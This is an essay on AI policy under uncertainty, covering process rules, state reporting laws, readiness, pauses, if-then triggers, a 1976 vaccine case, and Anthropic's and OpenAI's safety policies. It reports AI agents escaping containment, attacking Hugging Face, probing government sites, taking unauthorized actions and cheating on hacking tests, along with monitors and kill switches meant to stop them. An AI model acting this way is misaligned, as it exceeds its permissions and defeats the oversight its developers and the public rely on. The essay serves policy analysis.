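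People who want to wait can point to past mistakes in regulation. Winter and Bullock disagree with Thierer but think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned more fossil fuels and polluted the air. They also contrast the US government's decision to mostly leave the early internet alone, which looks wise in hindsight, with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

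One argument against waiting is that it seems reasonable only if AI never becomes very powerful. Almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, however badly governments have regulated nuclear power stations. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission, governments will regulate it in any case, and they will probably do it badly if they have not prepared.

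Existing law also applies mostly after harm has occurred. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a good reason to prevent damage it could afford to pay for, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Thierer's approach is therefore most convincing for limited harms with an identifiable culprit, such as fraud committed with a chatbot's help.

The policy writer Anton Leicht has a different reason to hold back. He opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025, but he argues in *A Moving Target* that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively. The drafters of the EU's AI Act first aimed at finished products, such as software for screening job applicants. When general-purpose models became more important, they added rules based on training compute. Developers then began to get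 large improvements from computing power used after training, and the rules needed adjusting again.

Leicht considers two ways to find out what kind of AI a law should cover. Officials could look at where companies are building computing capacity, but the same chips can run very different systems. Or they could wait for effects on jobs, growth and safety, but a sudden improvement in AI could cause harm before those effects appear in statistics. He concedes that governments may learn which kind of AI matters only when it is too late.

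This is a good argument against writing one large, detailed law now, but a weaker one for waiting, because Leicht can't say what would end the wait. He does support transparency rules, more capable government agencies and better defences, but he thinks they fall well short of addressing the problem. He also thinks they make for bad politics, since few politicians want to campaign on a tiny solution to an enormous danger.

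### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that some rules should come before good evidence, because governments get the evidence through those rules. They are replying to the usual argument for waiting, which is that governments should have good evidence before they regulate.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may build, release or use. A process rule requires them to disclose, test, report or keep records, but leaves them free to release what they like. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that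 it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly.

Some rules cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Compute is a crude measure of danger, so a ban based on it could block harmless models. If the rule only requires developers to register their models, the worst result of covering harmless ones is that a few companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

The distinction between process rules and substantive rules is less clear in practice. A requirement to let outsiders test a model before its release is a process rule, but if the testing takes three months, it also delays the release by that long. If the regulator can then block the release because of the results, the rule has become substantive.

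Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased, so governments that rely on it will overlook some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Researchers prefer problems they can measure. Openly offensive statements about a group of people are fairly easy to detect and train away, but models trained this way still associate different groups with different words and ideas.

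The researchers are another source of bias. Most come from a few countries, and Western work on fairness tends to concentrate on race and gender, which leaves out caste and other divisions that matter in India. Many also depend on the AI industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

These biases seem real, and they probably lead the evidence to overstate some risks and understate others. A dramatic hacking test is easier to run and publicise than a ten-year study of how AI affects schoolchildren, and companies can gain from advertising how dangerous their models are. Requiring fuller records is still worthwhile because they would help to correct both errors.

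Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can misuse such calls but, like Easterly's analogies, it uses only cases in which the danger was real.

Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper's group calls the proposal vague and complains that it did not disclose five authors' industry ties. The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani's group also wanted model registration, testing, monitoring and incident reports, and Casper's group accepts that substantive rules may have to wait. The main difference is that Casper's group says what governments should require.

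One proposal lists 15 measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. It would also let courts compare a developer's safety records with its competitors'. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents can lose them a lawsuit. If every developer had to keep such records, companies could no longer protect themselves by leaving dangers unrecorded, and a company with unusually poor precautions would have a reason to improve them.

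The obvious objections to reporting rules are that they create burdensome paperwork and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require, and that if reports persuade a legislature to go further, the evidence will have served its purpose. Both answers are reasonable for a handful of rich companies, though even they may find independent assessments expensive. The earlier calculation valued a fairly good study of an alarming test at about $2 million per alarm, so even a moderately expensive process rule could pay for itself if it produced evidence of that quality in time.

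### What the reporting laws reveal

California tried something close to this when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The act follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by producing more evidence.

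According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it yearly. Before they release or modify one of their most advanced models, they must also publish a report that includes their risk assessment results. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, gives them 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". They have 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation.

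California's AI safety law faced its first big test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and the investigators it had let in, rather than through the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

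The state considers the attack exempt because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, loss of control over a model, or theft or alteration of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The fourth category is dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, which Mission Local reports counts only outside an evaluation. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. LawAI, a legal research institute, is less sure than the state that the attack was exempt, and calls the answer "far from clear".

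A reporting rule that mostly covers injuries can't give much early warning, because the evidence arrives only when the harm occurs. Near misses are the most useful incidents for a regulator, and SB 53 leaves most of them out.

The law also relies heavily on companies to describe themselves accurately. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. Winter and Bullock note that this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who notices an attack in the logs may have to rely on older laws,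 which protect people who report a violation but may not cover reports of a danger.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same gap as California's law. LawAI finds that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that both are now enacted, and New York's also requires developers to publish their safety plans. Sharing a definition saves companies some trouble, but it leaves the same incidents uncovered in all three states.

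California may close the gap. On 18 November 2026 the Governor's office announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations, which are not law, include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. In a forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) explains that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for urgency or the state finds another quick route. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in 2028.

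If developers had to report every test in which a model cheated, officials would receive far more reports than they could read, since UK testers found cheating in all of their hacking evaluations. A sensible rule would instead cover any case in which a model gets into a system its developer had no permission to use, even if it happens during a test and no one is hurt.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers also write a detailed safety framework and a report on each model, although Winter and Bullock note that developers don't always have to send these to the regulator. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had already enacted an incident reporting requirement.

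But the European rules may not cover incidents like those of summer 2026, which happened during tests, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Whistleblowers have had protection for reporting violations of the Act since August 2026, but generally not for reporting a danger that breaks no EU law.

Disclosure rules currently reveal much more about companies' plans than about the dangers that matter most, mainly because of how legislators wrote the rules. Legislators could fix this without limiting what anyone may release, but they would also have to pay for people who can check the reports.

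### Spending heavily on readiness

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such people. Their proposal, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that within ten years AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows which dangers will come with it. Building competent institutions takes years, so governments have to begin before they know what they will need.

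Winter and Bullock want reporting rules, outside audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better security against theft of model weights. They also want governments to hire more experts than they currently need and to keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, they argue, the 5% chance that it helps would justify the money many times over.

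Some first responses take companies little effort, but even these can be hard to keep in place. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced systems regularly report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government still abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

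Hiring is harder because AI companies can pay many times a government salary and American government hiring is slow. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock still consider that far too little. The number of people who can do the work is also limited, so a government that doubles its budget may mostly be bidding against other governments. And if the argument justifies almost any price for any useful measure, it doesn't help a government choose between measures.

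Readiness can also have a cost when officials use it badly. Suppose it costs the regulator 1 a year to stay ready, again in millions of dollars. Without preparation it can do nothing about a danger that causes a loss of 100, while a prepared regulator can prevent the loss by blocking a release at a cost of 5. Let r be the chance that a real danger appears in a given year, u the chance that the regulator then uses its powers, and f the chance that it needlessly blocks a harmless model that year. Preparation is worthwhile if

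95 × r × u > 1 + 5 × f.

If the regulator acts on every real danger and never needlessly blocks a model, preparation is worthwhile when r is above about 1%. If it acts on only half of real dangers and needlessly blocks a model once every five years, r has to be above about 4%. If it acts on only a tenth of real dangers, r has to be above 21%. Preparation is still worthwhile for a government that expects serious trouble, but its value depends heavily on whether anyone will use it.

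The US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 and lifted the limits within weeks, so it can act quickly and then stop. But Winter and Bullock think it has also misused its powers, because the Department of War, in a contract dispute with Anthropic, used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for lawful positions. For this reason they leave wider emergency powers off their list, even though a government would want those powers most if an AI system got out of control.

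California was too slow to require that developers be able to shut down their most powerful AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that included this requirement, saying that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he told state agencies to develop a similar requirement after the incidents of 2026. The 2024 bill did have problems, including a cost threshold that soon went out of date. But a shutdown procedure costs little to prepare and has no effect until someone uses it, so the state could have asked for one without waiting for proof that it would be needed.

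Officials who are given powers may be tempted to use them, and Winter and Bullock admit that they can't rule this out. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals give officials information instead of control. This answer works for testing and reporting, but it works less well for the last stage of their plan, in which the government is supposed to have the power to stop something.

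### Pausing before the disputes are settled

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds that post at Resolution, a research nonprofit he co-founded. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says we should pause now and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim that this number is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI safety, which he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

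In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview with Tom Reed, Irving says that all the evidence about whether companies can control their models comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways. Human supervisors can usually tell whether such a model has done good work. Once models are better than their supervisors, other models will increasingly have to judge them, and nobody knows whether they will still behave well.

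Irving has seen a small example of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new task. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on a model called Sparrow, which had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would readily write horribly racist poems. Developers can correct a mistake like that and try again, but they may not get another chance with a system that is cleverer than they are.

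Irving thinks conclusive evidence will take longer to arrive than the harm, which would make waiting for it pointless. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in two to three years, though he says it could take 10 to 20. He wants governments to build defences, pause briefly before especially dangerous training runs, and negotiate a longer slowdown between countries. During a brief pause, companies could move staff from improving their models to making them safe, and use safer training methods that would normally be too slow.

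A brief pause could be worthwhile even if the true probability were far below 50%, so long as the pause reduced it. This weakens the objection that nobody knows the probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor make about all such estimates. A better objection is that Irving's argument makes it hard to say when a pause should end, because a year without superintelligence won't settle the disputes if only superintelligence can settle them. Irving answers that theory and small-scale experiments could still show that some methods fail and others are promising. That is plausible, but he has an interest in believing it because such work is Resolution's research programme.

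He is probably right that a pause wouldn't wreck the economy. Companies have barely learned to use existing models, and he expects them to keep finding new uses for ten years even if nobody trained another model. He accepts that society would lose the extra benefits of better models.

Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would make the world safer, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries. Suppose one country leads and would otherwise build superintelligence first. Let g be the number of percentage points by which a pause makes its system less likely to cause a catastrophe. If a rival gets there first, let the risk be x points higher than it would have been without a pause. Let s be the chance that the pause allows the rival to overtake. The pause lowers total risk if

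s < g / (g + x).

If the pause makes the leader's system 10 points safer and the rival's would be 10 points more dangerous, the pause is worthwhile as long as the rival has less than a 50% chance of overtaking. If the pause gains only 2 points of safety, the limit falls to about 17%. If the rival's system would be no more dangerous than the leader's, any pause that improves safety lowers the total risk unless the rival is certain to overtake.

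A pause in AI development in one country can reduce the danger, especially if it is shorter than that country's lead. But the rival would be closer behind when the pause ended, which might make the leader less careful. This reasoning also leaves out disasters that a powerful AI system might have prevented, such as a pandemic. The benefit of a pause depends largely on how well companies would use the time, which both sides of the debate tend to discuss less than China.

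Agreement between countries would avoid most of this problem. Irving thinks that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could slow AI down if they agreed to. IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026) names three company heads who had just backed a slowdown: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. But Irving complains that company heads are interested only in steps that everyone takes together, so each of them can support a slowdown without slowing down. An agreement would also be difficult to enforce. A commenter on the forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that enforcement would not require a totalitarian world government, because countries have mostly contained nuclear weapons without one. But nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, and inspectors may find AI training harder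 to detect.

Some American politicians want more than a pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, so it has produced no information about AI risks beyond its supporters' public statements.

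The bill combines a reversible pause with a ban meant to be permanent. Irving's argument supports the pause much better than the ban. If the important questions are still open, Congress doesn't know enough to write a good permanent ban, and it would have to define superintelligence before anyone has seen it. A new department could be useful whether or not the ban passed, because it could hire people who understand the technology.

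### Matching the response to the situation

The four positions conflict less when each is used in the situation it suits best. The regulator can start with the response in the middle column and do more if the condition in the right column is met.

| Situation | First response | When to do more |
|---|---|---|
| A test is alarming, but outsiders can repeat it before the release | Get the records and repeat the test | The repeat will finish too late, or no result would change the decision |
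| A test is alarming and the developer is about to publish the weights | Hold publication for a few weeks and test in the meantime | The tests confirm the danger and nobody can fix it |
| A released model is attacking a known kind of target | Warn and protect the targets, and cut off the model's access | The attacks spread faster than people can repair their systems |
| Companies hold most of the evidence and report little of it | Require reports of near misses, with independent checks | The reports show a serious danger that companies are not dealing with |
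| The danger is vague, but new powers would take years to create | Hire experts, write the powers and practise using them | A specific danger appears |
| Harm to a few people would be limited, and they could sue | Enforce existing law | The harm spreads, or grows larger than the company could pay for |
| The danger is well established and companies profit from ignoring it | Pass a lasting limit that an agency can update | People find ways round the limit |
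| A catastrophe is plausible and conclusive evidence would come too late | Pause briefly, with a research plan, and seek agreement with other countries | The research finds no safe way to continue |

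## Setting triggers, review dates and expiry dates

Before any alarming result arrives, a regulator that holds back a release for a month should write down the conditions for extending the hold and for ending it. A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that starts a stated response when it is met.

Before the signal appears, nobody knows which company the rule will affect. Afterwards, the developer has a launch date and waiting customers, and its engineers will look for faults in the test. They will probably find some, as people did with the tests of summer 2026. The regulator then has to judge the evidence while resisting pressure, and it may not be able to tell whether the evidence or the pressure changed its mind. Setting the rule early also shortens R, the time a response needs, because officials have already debated what to do.

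Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such rules for AI companies in 2023, gives another reason in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about how soon a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect it soon think the rule will bring protections soon, while those who don't expect it think the rule will require little more than some testing.

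The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise somebody might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if models did any of several things, such as seeming to deceive people. Models have since done or nearly done all of these things, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause as if they had made the promise.

People in 2020 knew little about how language models would behave, so some triggers written then would probably have been bad ones. For example, a model can seem deceptive long before it is capable of doing much harm. A company may therefore have good reason to change a trigger, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has learned something about the danger or just got used to it. If the trigger is written down, they can at least see the change and ask for the reason.

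### A worked trigger

A usable trigger needs a measure, a threshold, a decision-maker, a response, a deadline and a condition for lifting the response. The example below is for the regulator and uses the same invented numbers as before.

| Part | The regulator's trigger |
|---|---|
| Measure | Attacks on machines outside the exercise, in 12 runs of a standard safety test before release |
| Threshold | One confirmed attack, which raises the probability of danger to about 10%, above the 5% at which blocking is worthwhile |
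| Who decides | A named official at the regulator, advised by an outside laboratory |
| Response | The laboratory studies the model, and the official holds the release if the study will finish too late |
| Deadline | The developer reports the attack within a day, the official decides within a week, and the laboratory reports within eight weeks |
| Condition for lifting | A clean study, which lowers the probability to about 2.4%. After a bad one, which raises it to about 47%, two clean retests |

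The release is six weeks away and the study takes eight, so waiting for the results would delay the release by about two weeks. The delay would be longer only if the results were bad.

The number of runs matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a harmless model attacks something in 1% of runs and a dangerous one in 7.4%. In 12 runs, the harmless model has an 11% chance of attacking at least once and the dangerous one has a 60% chance. In 300 runs, the harmless model has a 95% chance and the dangerous one is almost certain to attack, so a single attack would be almost no evidence of danger. A tester who can do 300 runs should set the threshold at about 10 attacks, because harmless models would average 3 and dangerous ones 22.

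The trigger requires two clean retests after a bad study because one isn't enough to bring the probability back below 5%. This calculation ignores the developer's repair of the model, but even if the regulator thinks the repair had a 50% chance of working, one clean retest would leave the probability at 6.4%.

The rule also has to cover a study that never arrives. The probability is still 10%, which is a reason to keep the hold, but a hold that lasts until the study is finished can become a ban that nobody chose. The default should probably depend on who caused the delay. The hold should continue if the developer won't give the laboratory access to the model, but if the laboratory is slow, it should end on a fixed date, say after ten weeks, unless the official renews it in writing and gives reasons.

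### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

The American response to swine flu in 1976, one of four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted as false alarms, shows what can happen without a review point. In January and February, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Investigators found an unusual flu virus in four of them, according to a WNYC Studios interview with the public health scholar Harvey Fineberg. One soldier had left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The virus was a swine flu, of the type that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Officials did not know whether it would spread beyond the base.

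*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study the US health secretary requested, describes what the government did next. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country before December, and Congress provided $135 million.

Manufacturers needed months to make that much vaccine, so the government had to order it in the spring, but it could decide later whether to vaccinate people. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine advisory committee, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a pandemic was clearly under way. He spoke so mildly that other members barely remembered the suggestion. He also wanted to know what information might change the committee's mind, and a trigger is a written answer to that question.

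Other officials had reasons to decide everything at once. They feared that flu would spread faster than clinics could give injections, and they expected the public to blame them if people died while the vaccine sat in refrigerators. Neustadt and Fineberg's list of the programme's seven main features includes "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" and a failure to prepare for reconsidering the decision.

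The injections began on 1 October, delayed by disputes over legal liability and uncertainty about children's doses. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the pandemic never came. On 16 December officials suspended the programme to examine evidence that the vaccine was causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. The usual estimate is about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all.

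The government had about six months between the announcement and the first injection, and in that time swine flu caused no outbreak beyond Fort Dix. Suppose officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and had thought that if one were coming, there was an 80% chance that swine flu would appear elsewhere by October. By Bayes' rule, the quiet summer would have lowered the chance of a pandemic to about 2%. A review on 1 October, with a rule to store the vaccine unless swine flu had appeared in a second place, would have prevented the vaccinations and spared about 400 people a serious illness.

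It is harder to say whether storing the vaccine would have been the right decision at the time. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans whom the vaccine could have saved, and a tenth of them would still have died if the government had stored the vaccine until the first outbreak. If the chance of such a pandemic was 2%, waiting would have led to an expected 200 deaths, while the side effect killed a few dozen people at most. On these numbers, the government should have gone ahead with the injections.

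The review point would therefore have been most useful if clinics had been able to start vaccinating within days. Officials could have used the summer to settle liability and children's doses, and to plan the first injections for the people at highest risk. If a pandemic had then come, fewer people would have died waiting for the stored vaccine.

*Reflections*, the closing chapter of the 1978 study, discusses a recommendation from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office wanted officials who act on very limited science to set points at which they will formally re-evaluate the programme.

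The December suspension had no condition for lifting it either. When a different flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine. Joseph Califano, who had been health secretary for less than two weeks, had to decide from scratch whether to release it. He released it for people at high risk.

### If-then commitments

AI companies began to publish triggers in late 2023. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model's release or further development if those protections are missing.

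Karnofsky gives an example of an if-then commitment about weapons of mass destruction. It considers a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

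It is hard to measure whether a model has reached this point. Ideally, testers would give novices basic equipment and the model, and see whether they made a weapon more often than novices without the model, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Testers can have people practise similar steps with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. Usually they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than coaching somebody through the whole process, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well may be safe too.

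Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so the protections start when tests suggest the capability is near. A buffer causes more false alarms but fewer misses.

Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing each other in the long run, and he wants regulation to replace these promises eventually. He suggests that, until then, a commitment could include an escape clause that frees a developer if a competitor without such rules is close to overtaking it. He thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his marriage to Anthropic's president, though his call for rules stricter than companies would choose for themselves doesn't obviously serve that interest.

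### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used a buffer of this kind in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, with Level 3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied level 3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether the model needed them, because it "could not rule out the need". The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had decided to use the protections on its next top model before it knew these results, partly to be ready and partly to get practice.

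The protections included filters that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons, rewards for people who found ways round the filters, and exemptions for vetted users. To make the weights harder to steal, Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its systems and required a second person to authorise some actions. The filters sometimes blocked legitimate requests and used a moderate amount of extra computing power.

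This seems a sensible response to weak evidence. The protections were a small burden compared with the harm of a biological attack, so the break-even probability was very low. "We can't rule it out" is a reasonable trigger for a filter but would be a terrible one for a ban, because nobody can completely rule out a danger.

Anthropic also said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might return to the older protections if the model turned out not to need the new ones. But it set no date for settling that question, and such questions have proved hard to settle. In a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful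 models are available by the time such studies finish.

E, the time until useful evidence arrives, had grown longer than the life of a model. A condition for lifting a measure is not much use if the evidence it depends on always comes too late. The company now promises to maintain or strengthen the level 3 protections, so a precaution for one model has become a standing rule. That does little harm when the measure is a narrow filter, but it would matter a great deal for a ban.

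### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. On 20 July it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it later brought them back one by one.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and monitor more of its runs. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. Many runs of its upcoming model Astra also stayed on hold because of the model's hacking ability.

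OpenAI also set a trigger for future incidents. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rightly requires proof for continuing rather than for pausing, since a short pause does much less harm than a real breach. The monitoring takes a fair amount of computing power, roughly 20% of what the work it covers uses.

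People should rehearse a response before they rely on it. On 20 September an agent in a search exercise got round its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a Chinese state television report citing OpenAI's account, says the alarm came within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but ending the run took two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule covered this alarm, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the company's kill switch failed, which may explain the delay.

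OpenAI announced a second pause in training on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that before ending the pause, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system again to look for others. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a vaguer condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. OpenAI added that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

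OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had barred internet access and directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

The second pause had a clearer condition for ending than the first, but OpenAI wrote that condition after the incident and judged for itself whether it had met it. Its judgement in August had not held up well, since an agent got out about a month after the company announced its improvements. METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and said they had not verified the company's repairs to those flaws. A better rule would name an outside tester in advance and continue the pause until that tester agreed to end it.

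Anthropic also paused training in some environments after its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and make its test environments more secure.

### How triggers fail

SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. Both figures were stand-ins for the model's capability. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model competitive with leading American ones and reported that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million. The bill would have let a state agency change the 10^26 figure from 2027, but the $100 million was fixed in the text, so lowering it would have required a new law.

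The DeepSeek example is slightly weaker than it looks, because the company's figure left out its earlier experiments and nobody showed that the model posed the dangers the bill was meant to prevent. But developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same ability, so any fixed spending threshold will cover a smaller share of capable models each year. Spending and compute thresholds are better used to decide who must run tests, and the results should trigger anything stricter. An agency should be able to update the thresholds without a new law.

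A trigger can also leave out the most important part of the danger. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, reports that two Canadian doctors criticized the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. They said the World Health Organization had dropped widespread and severe disease from its definition of a pandemic, and that a virus then appeared that met the new definition but not the old one. They blamed the overreaction on following existing plans too rigidly. If they were right, a trigger that measured severity as well as spread would have allowed a milder response.

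Whoever writes a trigger may change it as the threshold approaches. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 of its policy by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Opus 4 under level 3 without publicly defining level 4, although the company said the model didn't need level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

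A larger change followed in February 2026. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of early December 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. But it promises to keep to those measures in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

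In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because Anthropic says it developed its weapons filters to comply with level 3. Its argument about competitors may also be correct. But the promise to pause was most valuable when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels it expected to be hardest to meet.

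Anthropic has also adjusted individual thresholds. Under Version 3.4, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to this threshold and to the one for novel weapons. The company may have learned how to write better thresholds. To avoid suspicion, a developer could apply a new threshold only to models it hasn't begun to test, and publish how current models score on the old one.

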